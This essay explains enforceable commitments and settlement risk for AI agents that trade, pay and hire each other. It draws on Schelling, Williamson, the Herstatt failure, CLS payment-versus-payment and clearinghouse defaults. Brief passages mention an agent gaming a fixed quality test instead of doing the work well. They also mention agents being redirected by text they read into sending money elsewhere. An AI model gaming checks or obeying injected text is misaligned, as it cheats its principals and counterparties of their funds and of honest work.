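# Enforceable commitments between AI agents under settlement risk

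## The gap between agreeing and performing

An enforceable commitment is a promise that, when it comes due, the party who made it has good reason to keep or no way to break. Trade needs such commitments because the two sides of a deal usually agree on terms first and do their parts later, seldom at the same time, and whoever goes first can end up with nothing. Banks, exchanges and merchants have long managed this problem, mostly with tools designed for deals between people or companies. AI agents now face it too. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that negotiates, pays or does work for a person or organisation, called its principal, without approval of each step. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, describe agents that may buy data and computing power, hire other agents for specialised tasks and manage money on someone else's behalf.

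An agreement settles what each side owes, and performance means doing it, such as by sending the payment or handing over the goods. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from the CPMI, a committee of central banks, defines settlement as the discharge of an obligation under the terms of the contract, which in practice means transferring what the parties agreed. Finality is the point after which nobody can undo the transfer. Some transfers are only provisional, meaning that one of the parties keeps a right to revoke them. A seller who ships as soon as a provisional payment arrives may lose both the goods and the money. The risk glossary in the ITU's *Interoperability* lists this danger as finality risk.

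### A sale between two agents

Suppose one agent agrees to clean a dataset and deliver it to another for 100. If the buyer pays and the seller never delivers, the buyer loses 100. This is an example of settlement risk, the risk of handing over one side of a trade without receiving the other. If the seller instead pulls out before anyone has paid or done any work, the buyer keeps its money but has to find another supplier. If the next cheapest one charges 110, the buyer loses 10, which is an example of replacement-cost risk.

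The CPMI uses "settlement risk" for the risk that a settlement fails to take place as expected, and calls the larger danger, losing the full sum, "principal risk" (where "principal" means the sum at stake, not the person an agent works for). For two agents trading directly, it is more useful to limit "settlement risk" to that larger danger. Bank supervisors separate it from replacement cost because the remedies differ. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory guidance for managing risks associated with the settlement of foreign exchange* (2013) tells banks to eliminate the risk of losing the full sum, wherever practicable, by using systems in which one payment becomes final only if the other does. It asks banks only to mitigate replacement-cost risk prudently. The BIS's *Foreign exchange risks* (2026) keeps the same division and also lists liquidity risk, the trouble that comes from money arriving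 late.

The dataset sale can end in four ways.

| Outcome | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Both perform | +40 | +50 |
| Buyer pays, seller does no work | +100 | −100 |
| Seller delivers, buyer does not pay | −60 | +150 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

If the two agents will never deal again and no third party enforces the agreement, the seller has no reason to deliver once the buyer has paid. It keeps the 100 either way, and the work would cost it 60. If the seller delivers first, the buyer has no reason to pay, because it already has the data and paying would cost it 100. Asking for the data back would not help much, since the buyer could easily keep a copy. Both agents can work this out beforehand, so neither will perform first, and they lose a joint gain of 90.

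The economist Thomas Schelling described this game in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), writing, "Whoever goes first, the other has an incentive to cheat." Moving at the same moment does not solve the problem, because both sides are then tempted to cheat and each expects the other to do so. Schelling did find one advantage in taking turns. If one side can bind itself, the other can safely go first, so the dataset sale needs only one reliable promise instead of the two that simultaneous moves would require.

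### When a promise holds

Whether the side that moves second keeps its word comes down to a comparison. The cost of performing must not exceed what a breach would cost:

*c* ≤ *p*₁*K* + *p*₂*F* + *p*₃*L*

Here *c* is the cost of performing once the other side has performed. *K* is collateral, an asset that a party pledges and forfeits if it fails to perform. *F* is the profit on future business that a breach would destroy, and *L* is the legal penalty. Each *p* is the chance that someone detects the breach and acts on it, and these chances can differ widely. A program that holds collateral may seize it within seconds, while a lawsuit over a sum of 100 may never begin.

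Delivering costs the seller 60 in this example. If it breaches, it has a 90% chance of losing a pledge of 50, an even chance of losing future business worth 40, and a 5% chance of having to pay a court award of 100. These expected losses are 45, 20 and 5, for a total of 70, so the seller delivers. If it could escape its bad reputation and keep its customers, the 20 would disappear, and the remaining 50 would be too little to make it deliver. An expected loss of 70 would also be too little to make a buyer pay after receiving the data, because paying costs the buyer the full price of 100. It is therefore cheaper in this sale to bind the seller and have the buyer pay first. Deterring a breach is separate from compensating the buyer for one. If a seller pledges 60, breaches anyway and forfeits the pledge to the buyer, the buyer is still 40 short of the 100 it paid.

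The probabilities matter as much as the sums. A buyer can see that a file has arrived, but poor cleaning may show up weeks later or never. Schelling noted that when nobody can observe performance directly, the parties may have to base the bargain on something they can observe, as when a firm pays a salesman a commission on sales rather than for skill or effort. Two agents could likewise base theirs on the share of rows that pass a fixed test, though the seller would then have reason to aim at passing the test rather than cleaning the data well.

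The cost of performing can also grow as an agent earns trust. Gatta and colleagues model an agent that at each step either serves its customers or takes what they have entrusted to it and starts again with a damaged name or a new one. If customers entrust a volume *v*, the agent can take a share *θ* of it, a breach forfeits a stake of *κ* per unit, and recovering from the breach costs *R*, then cheating brings in

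(*θ* − *κ*)*v* − *R*

at once. Honest work brings in a fee, less the cost of good service and of tying up the stake. Take an agent with 1,000 in its care that could take 80% of it, has staked 50%, earns a 5% fee and would need 50 to re-establish itself. Cheating yields 250, honest service at most 50. The future earnings that a breach would destroy must therefore be worth at least 200, or the agent cheats. A better reputation attracts more volume, which raises the value of staying honest and the sum within reach at the same time. Raising the stake helps, at a price: money locked up as a stake is a cost to honest agents too.

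Banks, exchanges and software engineers have tried remedies that change a term in the inequality, remove the gap in time, or make breach impossible. Collateral at a clearinghouse raises *K*. Banks adopted payment-versus-payment in response to losses like those from the failure of Herstatt Bank in 1974. It makes each payment final only if the other is, so neither side goes first. A program that blocks any action outside the contract prevents the agent from breaching it, whatever the agent's incentives.

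That last possibility is especially appealing with AI, because the inequality assumes a party that weighs costs and knows what it wants. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that nobody can be sure what a given agent is optimising, even though developers build AI systems by optimisation and standard economic models therefore seem to fit them. An agent might keep a promise it would gain by breaking, or break one at a loss to its own principal, which no amount of collateral can rule out.

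### Binding oneself and giving hostages

Most of Schelling's essay concerns commitment as a way to win. In one example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by giving up the choice to pay more, which works because he can't undo the bet and the seller can see it.

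A promise uses the same device for the other side's benefit. Schelling notes that business textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. It is a privilege because a firm that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow. He then describes cases in which a promise fails because nothing backs it. A contractor may have no assets to pay damages if he loses a suit, or a party may have no audience to whom it can pledge its reputation. In such cases, he writes, the parties may have to settle for a different bargain or may fail to reach one at all.

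As Schelling also saw, the seller can try to undo the bet on the house by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. Collateral has the same weakness, since it binds only as long as the holder cannot be bribed or talked into returning it.

Where nothing else backs a promise, the parties can split the deal into small steps. In Schelling's example, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. If they alternate small gifts instead, neither ever risks more than one small loss, and each gift shows good faith for the next. The dataset could change hands in ten parts at 10 apiece. After the last part, though, there is no further business to protect. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, points to this limit in Lester Telser's account of self-enforcing agreements, where the only sanction is to stop dealing. Any sequence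 of trades with a known end unravels, because each side gains by cheating at the last step, so neither trusts the step before it, and so on back to the start.

Oliver Williamson's own answer was the hostage, which he had proposed two years earlier in *Credible Commitments* (1983). He argued that economists had neglected commitments, which support exchange, as opposed to threats, which serve rivalry. In business a hostage is usually property. He quotes Benjamin Klein on franchising, where the chain may require the operator to rent the site from it on a short lease. An operator who cheats on quality loses the lease and the money sunk in the outlet. Klein's rule is that this loss must exceed the gain from cheating, which is the inequality above with collateral as its only term.

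The model in the book explains why anyone would give a hostage willingly. Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier must spend 10 on equipment that is useless for any other customer, then 20 to make the product. The buyer orders in advance without knowing what the product will be worth to it. Any value from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the buyer may cancel once it finds out. If cancelling is free, the supplier has to recover its 10 from the orders that survive, and its break-even price is about 35.5. The buyer then cancels whenever the product turns out to be worth less than that, even though making it would cost only 20. If the buyer instead pledges 10, which the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels, the break-even price falls to 30 and the buyer cancels only when the product is worth less than 20. The buyer benefits from giving the hostage, because its average gain rises from about 20.8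 to 22. A dataset seller that does its cleaning before payment is in the same position as this supplier. It has spent the 60, delivery costs it almost nothing, and the buyer can now walk away or haggle.

Williamson gives reasons to doubt that cash is the ideal hostage. The holder may provoke a breach in order to keep the money, or claim to have invested 10 when it invested less. And since no contract foresees everything, the two sides can argue about whether anyone broke it. He therefore advises that a king who must give up one of two equally loved daughters to show good faith should send the ugly one, because the other side has less reason to keep her. Such a hostage deters a breach without tempting its holder, but does little to compensate the holder if a breach occurs.

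Hostages also fail when the holder misjudges what they are worth. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells of King Stephen of England, who took a son of John Marshal as security for an agreement. John used the respite to bring in supplies and troops, and when Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he could make more sons. Stephen had overestimated the boy's value to his father, and he was not hard-hearted enough to carry out the threat. If a program seizes a pledge automatically, mercy can't prevent the seizure. But the holder can still overestimate the pledge's value to the other side, for instance when the agent's principal is rich enough not to miss the money.

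Software may give agents another way to bind themselves. Schelling noted that a negotiator's position is firmer when the other side can see that he cannot change his instructions. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may read each other's source code and base their choices on it. They cite a 2004 result by Moshe Tennenholtz showing that, with such programs, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which is the structure of the dataset sale. An agent could in principle promise delivery by showing code that delivers. The other side would still need proof that the agent is running the code it showed, and would learn little about what a language model will do by inspecting its billions of parameters.

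### AI agents as parties to a promise

As Xu (2026) observes in *The Agent Economy*, an AI agent has nothing to pledge unless someone gives it assets, so *K* is zero by default. An agent is generally not a legal person, so *L* depends on reaching a person or company behind it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would require every agent to prove that link to its counterparties. An agent's operator can also copy it or restart it under a new name, and Gatta and colleagues show that the loss of future business then deters it much less. Text that an agent reads can redirect it, so even an agent with every reason to perform may send the money elsewhere. One AI agent's post, quoted in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), proposes spending limits to stop such attacks from draining wallets. Agents also act faster than people can review, often on payments so small that, according to Xu, human oversight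 would cost far more than the payment itself. Software must therefore handle most of the detection of breaches and the response to them.

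## Herstatt Bank and payment-versus-payment

Two banks that exchange currencies face the same problem as the agents in the dataset sale, except that both sides owe money. In 1974 each payment went through the home country of its currency, so a bank that sold Deutsche marks for dollars paid in Frankfurt and then waited for New York to open. The failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank, showed the risk of that wait. Herstatt was only the 35th-largest bank in Germany, according to Norman (2015), in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt*. But it traded currencies heavily, and in June 1974 it turned out to have lost about DM470 million. Schenk (2021), in *The Development of International Correspondent Banking in the USA 1970–89*, describes how its traders could hide their positions with a cancel key on the bank's computer that kept trades off the daily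 printout.

### 26 June 1974

Morgan Guaranty, a New York bank, paid Herstatt DM33.2 million through the Frankfurt clearing that day. In return, Morgan was to receive $13 million in New York from Chase Manhattan, which held Herstatt's dollar account. In other trades Herstatt paid first. At about 11 am in Germany (6 am in New York), it paid DM31 million to Delbrueck, a private German bank that owed it $12.5 million in exchange.

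The German authorities closed Herstatt at 3.30 pm in Germany, which was 10.30 am in New York. Delbrueck later sued its own New York bank, Manufacturers Hanover, over what happened next. The judge, Broderick (1979), set out the events in *Delbrueck & Co. v. Manufacturers Hanover Trust Co*. A German news ticker carried the story at 10.34 New York time. Chase heard a minute later and froze Herstatt's account, so Morgan Guaranty never got its dollars, but Chase still accepted payments into the account.

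Delbrueck learned of Herstatt's closure at 10.45 but did not telex Manufacturers until 11.30. The telex cancelled a $10 million payment due the next day, but not the $12.5 million due that day. Manufacturers had entered the $12.5 million the previous day in CHIPS, the New York banks' computer network for international payments. A clerk released it in two transfers at 11.36 and 11.37, a few minutes after someone elsewhere in the bank had heard of the closure by telephone. Delbrueck rang at noon to stop the payment. By two o'clock Chase had refused to return the money.

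Delbrueck lost its case. On appeal, Moore (1979) held in *Delbrueck & Co. v. Manufacturers Hanover Trust Company* that the transfers were final when released, even though Chase did not enter them in Herstatt's account until about 9 pm. Delbrueck had already received its marks, so a successful recall would have left it holding both currencies. Morgan Guaranty had paid its marks but had not received its dollars.

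The sums were modest for such a famous failure. *Settlement risk in foreign exchange markets and CLS Bank* (Galati, 2002) estimates that Herstatt had about $200 million of trades due to settle. Schenk found that it had asked Chase to pay out about $352 million that day, a gross figure that does not subtract the dollars other banks were due to send it. Among London banks, Hill Samuel lost $21 million on swaps and Williams and Glyn's lost $9 million in deposits, according to a table in Banque de France's *Systems operating on a payment versus payment basis* (2018). Safer settlement might have prevented some of Hill Samuel's loss, but it would not have reduced Williams and Glyn's, because a depositor has lent the bank money and is not exchanging anything.

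### A market in which nobody would pay first

The next day, many banks told their correspondent banks in New York, which made dollar payments for them, to send nothing until the matching payment had arrived. Each bank relied on incoming money to cover what it sent out, so one refusal led to others. Charles Coombs of the New York Fed told fellow central bankers that on two or three days the clearing ran until 1 am. By Monday 1 July, Schenk writes, virtually nobody was paying, which was the same stalemate as in the dataset sale but across a whole market.

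The New York Clearing House, which ran CHIPS, got payments moving by making them provisional. It treated every stored payment as released but let banks recall any of them until 10 am the next day. Banks recalled only two on the first morning, but the recall of a $16 million payment that Chase had made for a Milan bank so angered the three main Swiss banks that they agreed to stop dealing with their New York correspondents. European banks now had to wait until the end of the following day to learn whether they could keep a payment. Norman reports that London's clearing banks refused sterling payment orders with a similar condition, and that smaller banks found it hard to trade at all. Several overseas banks asked Charterhouse Japhet, a London merchant bank, to put up cover until they had received its side of the trade, but it refused. The right of recall lasted until 4 November.

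Estimates of the fall in New York payments differ. Galati puts it at 60% over three days. Schenk, using a New York Fed memo, puts it at 40%, from about $60 billion a day to $36 billion. Since 36 is 60% of 60, someone may have mistaken a fall *to* 60% for a fall *by* 60%.

Time zones were only part of the problem. In a 1995 survey cited by Galati, central banks found that after a bank could no longer cancel its own payment, it commonly waited one or two business days for final payment in the other currency. It could take the bank another day or two to confirm that the money had arrived. A bank could therefore keep paying a counterparty for days without knowing that the counterparty had stopped paying it.

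### KfW pays Lehman Brothers

Thirty-four years later, the German state bank KfW suffered the same kind of loss as Herstatt's counterparties. On Monday 15 September 2008, it sent money to the American investment bank Lehman Brothers under a currency swap, just before Lehman filed for bankruptcy. Reuters' *GERMANY*, a report on the police search that followed, gives the sum as €319 million. The payment was automated, according to DW's *Germany's "Dumbest Bank" to Press Charges Against Own Staff* (2008), and Lehman never sent the $500 million due in return, so KfW had to claim the money alongside other creditors. The newspaper Dawn later reported that KfW had failed to refresh a check on its counterparty that would have stopped the transaction.

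The Local's *KfW transfer to Lehman reportedly no mistake* (2008) relays a German newspaper's report that KfW staff saw beforehand that Lehman was in trouble and chose to go ahead, so the transfer may not have been only a computer error. In either case, KfW sent its euros on the agreed date, and the payment was not conditional on receiving Lehman's dollars. A fresh check on Lehman would have helped that Monday, but a counterparty can pass a check and fail an hour later. It is therefore safer to make each payment conditional on the other than on a judgement about the counterparty's solvency.

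### How CLS settles a trade

Securities markets already had a rule called delivery-versus-payment, under which the buyer receives the securities if and only if the seller receives the money. Payment-versus-payment applies the same condition to an exchange of two currencies. A group of large currency-trading banks set up CLS (Continuous Linked Settlement) Bank in 1997 to put it into practice. CLS opened in September 2002 with seven currencies and now settles 18. Each member has an account at CLS with a separate balance in every currency, and CLS has its own account at each currency's central bank.

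Galati describes the working day as it was in 2002, in Central European Time:

1. By midnight both members send in the details of their trade, and CLS checks that the two versions match.
2. At 6.30 am CLS adds up each member's trades and tells it what it owes in each currency after offsetting purchases against sales. A bank that has sold €500 million and bought €480 million pays in only €20 million.
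3. Between 7 am and noon members pay in what they owe through the central banks, to hourly deadlines.
4. CLS settles the trades one at a time and in full, debiting and crediting both members for both currencies at the same moment. If a trade would break its risk limits, CLS moves neither currency.
5. CLS pays out what members are due, again through the central banks.

Members therefore settle every trade at its full value but send only the net amounts. According to Galati, this kind of netting among many banks cut the payments it covered by an estimated 70%, compared with 50% when banks netted in pairs.

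Suppose bank A sells €100 million to bank B for $110 million, neither has any other trades that day, and A has paid in its euros. CLS can settle the trade before B has paid in all its dollars, but it requires that B's total balance across all currencies never falls below zero. To allow for changes in exchange rates, it applies a "haircut", counting what a member holds as worth less than the market price and what it owes as worth more.

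Suppose the haircut is 5% each way and B has paid in $11 million. Settling the trade would give B €100 million, which CLS would count as $104.5 million instead of $110 million. B would still owe $99 million, which CLS would count as $103.95 million. B's balance would be just above zero, so the trade could settle, provided B was also within the separate limits on what it may owe in each currency. B couldn't then withdraw the euros without paying in more dollars, because the withdrawal would push its balance below zero.

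If B fails at this point, CLS still has B's €100 million. It swaps the euros for dollars with banks that have agreed in advance to supply them, and pays A the full $110 million. The euros cover the missing $99 million unless the euro falls by more than 10% in a day, to below 99 cents. The surviving members would share any shortfall. The standby banks could also run short of dollars or fail, and A might then receive a different currency from the one it bought.

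If B fails before it has paid in enough for the trade to settle, the trade simply doesn't settle and A keeps its euros.

### What bank A can still lose

A still wants dollars. Suppose B fails before paying anything in, and the euro has meanwhile fallen from $1.10 to $1.07. The table compares A's position with the one it would be in if it had paid B directly.

| | A paid B directly | A used CLS |
|---|---|---|
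| Euros A still has | none | €100 million |
| Dollars A has received from B | none | none |
| A's loss | up to $110 million | $3 million |
| Dollars A must find that day | $110 million | $110 million |

The $3 million is replacement-cost risk, which stays with A because CLS only settles the trade and, unlike a clearinghouse, never takes over B's side of it.

The last row of the table is the need for liquidity. If A had promised the $110 million to someone else that afternoon, it must borrow dollars or sell its euros quickly, perhaps just after news of B's failure has reached the market. When CLS drops B's trades, it recalculates what other members must pay in, so they may also have to find money at short notice. Members can reduce their payments to CLS with in/out swaps, but one leg of each swap settles outside CLS, without payment-versus-payment. As Galati points out, this brings back some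 of the risk that the banks built CLS to remove.

Payment-versus-payment also addresses the fear behind the 1974 freeze. *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (2026), a BIS article, argues that a bank has less reason to withhold payment when it knows its payment will go through only if the other one does. Banks have this assurance only for trades settled inside the system. Norman notes that banks delayed sterling payments in October 2008, in the days before the British government rescued Royal Bank of Scotland, even though CLS had been running for six years.

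### How much currency trading uses it

In April 2025 the BIS surveyed how banks in 49 jurisdictions settled their currency trades, and published the results in June 2026. On an average day the banks settled just over $14 trillion. About $5.2 trillion of this, or 36%, went through payment-versus-payment systems. Another $7.6 trillion, or 54%, settled by methods that reduce the risk without removing it. For the remaining 10%, over $1.4 trillion, each side sent its full payment separately, as Morgan Guaranty did in 1974.

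The middle group covers quite different arrangements. Transfers within one banking group made up 35% of all settlement and are fairly safe, unless a national authority freezes one part of a failing group. Netting between two parties covered 15%, reducing $2.2 trillion of obligations to $337 billion in payments. Another 3% passed through accounts where the dealer could hold back its own payment until the customer had paid or posted enough collateral. That protects the dealer, but the customer may have to pay first.

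Treating all trades settled outside payment-versus-payment alike overstates the danger. Central Banking's *More than 60% of FX trades face Herstatt risk* counted 64% of trades as at risk, a figure that includes transfers between branches of one bank as well as unprotected payments to unrelated parties. The outlet soon reran the story as *More than $1.4tn of daily FX trades face Herstatt risk*, using only the fully exposed amount. Failures are rare. At the end of April 2025, only 0.01% of the month's obligations were overdue and unsettled. But a single failure can cost the full value of the trade, and Herstatt's counterparties had little warning.

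Some of the fully exposed trades need not have been. A quarter of them, worth $347 billion a day, could have used payment-versus-payment. Dealers may have missed the cut-off times, struggled to meet tight payment schedules or wanted to limit their exposure to the banks that handle their payments to and from the system. The rest were not eligible, for reasons that overlap:

| Reason | Share of ineligible trades |
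|---|---|
| The counterparty had no direct or indirect access to a suitable system | 57% |
| The type of trade did not qualify | 37% |
| The currency pair did not qualify | 36% |

Same-day trades, for example, didn't qualify because members must send their instructions the night before. Adding currencies and widening access would help with the other two problems, but both take time. A currency needs reliable payment systems and laws that make settlement final before a system can add it. For currencies CLS does not support, its *Statement on the BIS 2025 Triennial Survey’s assessment of FX settlement risk* (2026) points to tools such as netting.

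The trade publication FX Markets reports a much higher share for payment-versus-payment, 56%, barely up from 54% in 2006. Both 36% and 56% come from the same BIS data. The 2006 survey left out transfers within banking groups, so the BIS also left them out of the 2025 figures when comparing the two years. Removing these transfers, worth roughly $5 trillion, shrinks the total to about $9.2 trillion, and the $5.2 trillion settled by payment-versus-payment is 56% of that. It also raises the fully exposed share from 10% to 15%, which is still well below the 32% of 2006. Most of that improvement came from netting, whose share nearly doubled to 23%. The figures without internal transfers are the better guide for agents that deal with strangers, and they show that even banks with decades of experience leave about a seventh of trades outside their own group unprotected.

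### What two agents would need

CLS can make one payment depend on another because it controls the accounts in which both are recorded. Two AI agents exchanging dollars for euros could use the same method, and so could an agent buying prepaid computing credits, if one operator kept both the money and the credits on its books. Swaps between blockchains don't need such an operator. CLS would be a poor fit for most agents. Its direct members are supervised banks, so an agent would have to go through its principal's bank. The agent also could not settle a trade on the day it was made.

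The dataset sale is harder. An operator could hold the buyer's 100 and the seller's file and release them together, as in delivery-versus-payment. This would stop the buyer from taking the data without paying and the seller from taking the money without sending a file, but it would not detect poorly cleaned data. CLS only has to check amounts because euros are interchangeable, whereas the value of a dataset or a report depends on its contents.

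A failed exchange also leaves the seller worse off than bank A, which can sell its euros to someone else. Perhaps nobody else wants the file on which the seller has spent 60. With a service, there may be nothing to hand over. An agent hired to watch a server for a month works hour by hour, and its operator can't withhold that work until the buyer pays or take it back if the buyer doesn't.

In such deals, one side still has to go first, and its agent may well be working from payment instructions set up days earlier. KfW's payment shows the danger of letting a date trigger the transfer. A safer agent would check just before paying that the other side is still performing, and would be able to stop the payment. At Manufacturers Hanover, news of Herstatt's closure reached one part of the bank about six minutes before a clerk in another part released the money. Software could pass on such a warning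 much faster, but it could also release the payment sooner.

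## Clearinghouses when a member defaults

CLS left bank A to bear a replacement cost of $3 million when bank B failed. A clearinghouse takes on that cost by becoming the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. If a trader's original counterparty fails, the trader still has a contract at the old price with the clearinghouse, which has collected money in advance to cover such failures. Clearinghouses mostly handle derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on a later price or interest rate. Many derivatives run for months or years, and either side could fail in that time.

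### One contract becomes two

Suppose a data centre agrees to sell a trader 1,000 hours of computing time next March at $2.00 an hour. When they submit the deal for clearing, the clearinghouse replaces their contract with two new ones. It buys 1,000 hours from the data centre and sells 1,000 hours to the trader, both at $2.00. Lawyers call this replacement novation. From then on, neither side needs to worry about the other's finances. *Warning and administrative fine* (2021), by the Swedish financial regulator Finansinspektionen, describes the result as a matched book, meaning that the clearinghouse has bought exactly what it has sold, so a price change costs it nothing as long as both sides pay.

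The trader then sells 800 of its hours to a research lab at $2.10. Without a clearinghouse, it would still owe the lab 800 hours if the data centre failed. With one, both of the trader's contracts are with the clearinghouse, so they offset each other and leave a purchase of 200 hours. This is called netting. CLS applies it to payments due on a single day, and a clearinghouse applies it to obligations that may be months away.

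If the price for March rises to $2.30, the data centre has lost $300 on its promise to sell at $2.00. It pays the $300 to the clearinghouse that day as variation margin, and the clearinghouse passes $140 to the trader and $160 to the lab. These daily payments stop losses from building up. If the data centre fails, the clearinghouse loses only from any rise in price between the last payment and when it finds another seller.

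Initial margin, which each side posts at the start, covers that last stretch. According to *Clearing risks in OTC derivatives markets* (2018), a BIS article, the amount depends on how likely large price moves are, how long the clearinghouse would need to close the position at a fair price, and how confident it wants to be that the margin will suffice. If price changes follow a bell curve and each day's change is independent of the last, then

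margin = *z* × *σ* × √*t* × *size*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the daily change, *t* is the number of days needed and *z* is 2.33 for 99% confidence. With a *σ* of 5 cents and two days to find another seller, the data centre must post about $165. If finding one would take eight days, it must post $330. Real prices make large jumps more often than a bell curve allows, and a clearinghouse that takes *σ* from a calm year will ask for too little.

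### Who pays, and in what order

When a member misses a margin call, the clearinghouse declares it in default but must keep paying the members on the other side of its trades. The clearinghouse hedges or sells the defaulter's position and covers any loss from a fixed sequence of funds, known as the default waterfall. It first uses the defaulter's initial margin, then the defaulter's contribution to the default fund, a pool into which every member pays. After that, it usually puts in some of its own capital before drawing on the other members' contributions, including those of members that never traded with the defaulter.

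Here is how a clearinghouse with 165 million available would meet a loss of 100 million, and then one of 200 million.

| Source, in order | Available | Loss of 100 | Loss of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulter's initial margin | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Defaulter's share of the default fund | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Clearinghouse's own capital | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Other members' shares of the default fund | 90 | 25 | 90 |
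| Still to find | – | 0 | 35 |

The smaller loss costs the other members 28% of what they had paid in. The larger one empties the fund, and the clearinghouse must cover another 35 million. It can demand extra cash from the surviving members or keep part of the variation margin it owes to members whose trades have gained. A member that has met all its obligations may then receive less than it was owed under its contract.

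A defaulting member's own money covers losses first, so members have a reason to be careful. The clearinghouse loses its own stake before it can use the other members' money, so it has a reason not to set margins too low. But that stake can also give it a reason to delay action against a struggling member. In one scenario in the BIS article, modelled on a Paris clearinghouse that failed in 1974, the clearinghouse puts off collecting margin from a struggling bank because declaring a default could cost it its own capital. A program would not delay for this reason, but it might declare a default when a payment was merely late.

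### Lehman's swaps, 2008

When Lehman Brothers failed, LCH.Clearnet cleared about half of the world's interest-rate swaps between banks. In a typical swap, one side pays a fixed rate and the other a floating rate on a notional sum that never changes hands. Lehman had 66,390 of these trades at LCH, with a notional total of $9 trillion. *The Lehman Case*, published by the clearinghouses' industry association, CCP Global, puts Lehman's initial margin at $2 billion, or about 0.02% of the notional total. That margin could be enough only if LCH quickly got rid of most of the interest-rate risk.

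On Monday 15 September, Lehman met its margin calls at LCH's Paris arm. According to Financial News, LCH's London arm declared two Lehman companies in default at 9.15, and by 9.40 six traders on call from member banks had started hedging. They made new trades that would gain value if Lehman's lost it, so that LCH would not have to rush the sale of the portfolio. LCH.Clearnet (2008) reported that its exposure had fallen by over 90% by 23 September. It then auctioned five hedged portfolios, one for each currency, among its members, and finished on 3 October. LCH.Clearnet announced in *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008) that it would not need the default fund. The operation used about 35% of the initial margin, or $700 million.

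LCH had assumed that the swap market would stay deep enough to trade in and that members would bid for a failed rival's positions. Both assumptions held when Lehman defaulted, in one of the worst months in banking history. *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (Bell and Holden, BIS, 2018) credits LCH's preparation but also Lehman's portfolio, which was fairly balanced and part of a larger market. Most of Lehman's derivatives were outside any clearinghouse, and settling those took years and several lawsuits.

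The same bankruptcy went less smoothly in Chicago. The clearinghouse of the exchange group CME had to pay a dealer to take Lehman's interest-rate positions, and the payment was about 1.5 times the collateral held against them. Varma notes in *Lehman and the Derivative Exchanges* that CME might have taken a large loss without Lehman's spare collateral on other kinds of contract. He asks whether CME had required too little collateral or sold the positions in a panic.

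### One trader's bet on electricity, 2018

Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, was a direct member of the Swedish clearinghouse Nasdaq Clearing and the only individual among its commodity members. He had bet that the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices would narrow. On Monday 10 September 2018, weather forecasts and a change in German carbon policy widened it.

The gap between the two prices widened by €5.56 in a day. Since 2011 it had never changed by more than €1.60 in a day, and 99% of daily changes had been under €1. Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018) explains that the margin was meant to cover a change of about €4. Aas had met every margin call the week before, but on Monday he could not pay in full. Nasdaq declared him in default at 8.20 the next morning.

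Nasdaq feared that selling the position openly would push prices further against it, so it held a closed auction and invited four of its 166 members. The winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond Aas's collateral. Nasdaq's own capital covered €7 million of this, and the other members' contributions covered €107 million. Each member had to replace about 68% of its contribution. Nasdaq sent the notices on a Thursday with payment due the following Monday, and every member paid.

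Nasdaq had based Aas's margin on two-day price movements over the previous year, with an addition for the largest of them. It then gave him a 50% discount because German and Nordic prices usually moved in parallel. But his trade lost money when they stopped doing so, so the discount reduced his margin for the very risk he was taking. Nasdaq also charged nothing extra for the size of the position, although it was a large part of a shrinking market and would be expensive to sell. It had set both *σ* and *t* in the formula too low. The portfolio accounted for under 5% of the initial margin in the commodity service, but its failure used up about two-thirds of the service's default fund.

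After the default, Nasdaq Clearing raised its margins, which it said would shift risk from the default fund to the owner of the portfolio. The regulator, Finansinspektionen, found that Nasdaq Clearing's membership rules had not ensured that members had enough financial resources, and fined it SEK 300 million. An appeal court cut the fine to SEK 250 million, according to Finansinspektionen's *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*, and the case ended in October 2023. In *Investigation concerning risk management* (2021), Finansinspektionen also criticised the margin calculations and the size of the default fund, but closed that case because Nasdaq had a plan to correct them. Some press reports blamed the loss on a separate error in Nasdaq's margin software, but Finansinspektionen (2021) replied that it had not established any such link.

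### Hong Kong, October 1987

In Hong Kong's futures market, an exchange ran the trading, a clearing house collected margin, and a separate company, the Hong Kong Futures Guarantee Corporation, promised to pay if a member did not. The guarantor had HK$15 million in capital and about HK$7.5 million in reserves, while trading in futures on the Hang Seng share index had grown almost twentyfold in 17 months. The official inquiry under Ian Hay Davison, whose report is reprinted in part in SFC's *Establishment of the Securities and Futures Commission the Davison Report*, concluded that dividing these roles among three bodies confused responsibility and obstructed risk management.

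On Monday 19 October the index fell by 11%, and the futures fell by the most the exchange allowed in a day. Wall Street then had its largest one-day fall on record. The next morning the stock exchange closed for the rest of the week, and so did the futures exchange. The clearing house had called HK$382 million of margin, and by the end of Tuesday members still owed HK$108 million, almost five times everything the guarantor had. Customers had abandoned losing contracts, leaving their brokers to pay. With the market shut, nobody could sell the defaulters' positions.

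The deposit on a futures contract was HK$10,000. Brokers told the government that HK$2 billion would cover a 1,000-point fall on about 40,000 contracts, which is HK$50 per point per contract, so each deposit covered a 200-point fall. When trading resumed on 26 October, the index fell 1,120 points, or 33%.

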